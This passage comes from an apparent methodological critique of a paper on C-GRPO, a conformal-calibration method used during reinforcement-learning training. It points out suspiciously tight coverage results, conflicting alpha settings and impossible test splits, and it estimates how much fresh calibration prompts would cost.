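Unlike Pan and colleagues, Fayyazi and colleagues measured coverage on outputs of the later policy, using separate test prompts at step 300. Coverage was within 0.9 percentage points of the target on all six benchmarks. That is surprisingly close, because with 200 calibration prompts and 400 test prompts, chance alone should typically produce gaps of 3 to 4 points (own arithmetic). Averaging over sample sizes or checkpoints could reduce these gaps somewhat, but the paper doesn't describe any.

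The reported settings also conflict. For HumanEval, the paper pairs an alpha of 0.90 with a coverage target of 90%, but that alpha implies a target of 10%. For GSM8K, it gives a starting alpha of 0.12 but elsewhere states that the initial model solved only about 40% of problems within 32 outputs, which would make alpha 0.65. The data splits are also unclear. The paper describes 200 calibration prompts and at least 200 separate test prompts per benchmark, but HumanEval has only 164 problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198.

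### The cost of fresh calibration prompts

Using new prompts for each of the six calibrations would restore the guarantee at every checkpoint, provided each calibration also used one half of its prompts for alpha and the other half for the thresholds. This would take 1,200 labelled prompts instead of 200, as many as the 300 training steps use (own arithmetic). Computation would stay the same, because C-GRPO already generates new outputs for each calibration. The extra prompts are easy to get for school mathematics, which has plenty of problems with known answers, but labelling would cost six times as much if an expert had to write each reference answer.

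A developer could instead divide the existing 200 prompts into six groups of 33. At a fixed alpha of 0.12, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would rise from 2.3 to about 5.5 percentage points. If only the final policy needs a guarantee, one fresh set of 200 prompts after training is enough, even if training reused the earlier prompts many times (own derivation and arithmetic).
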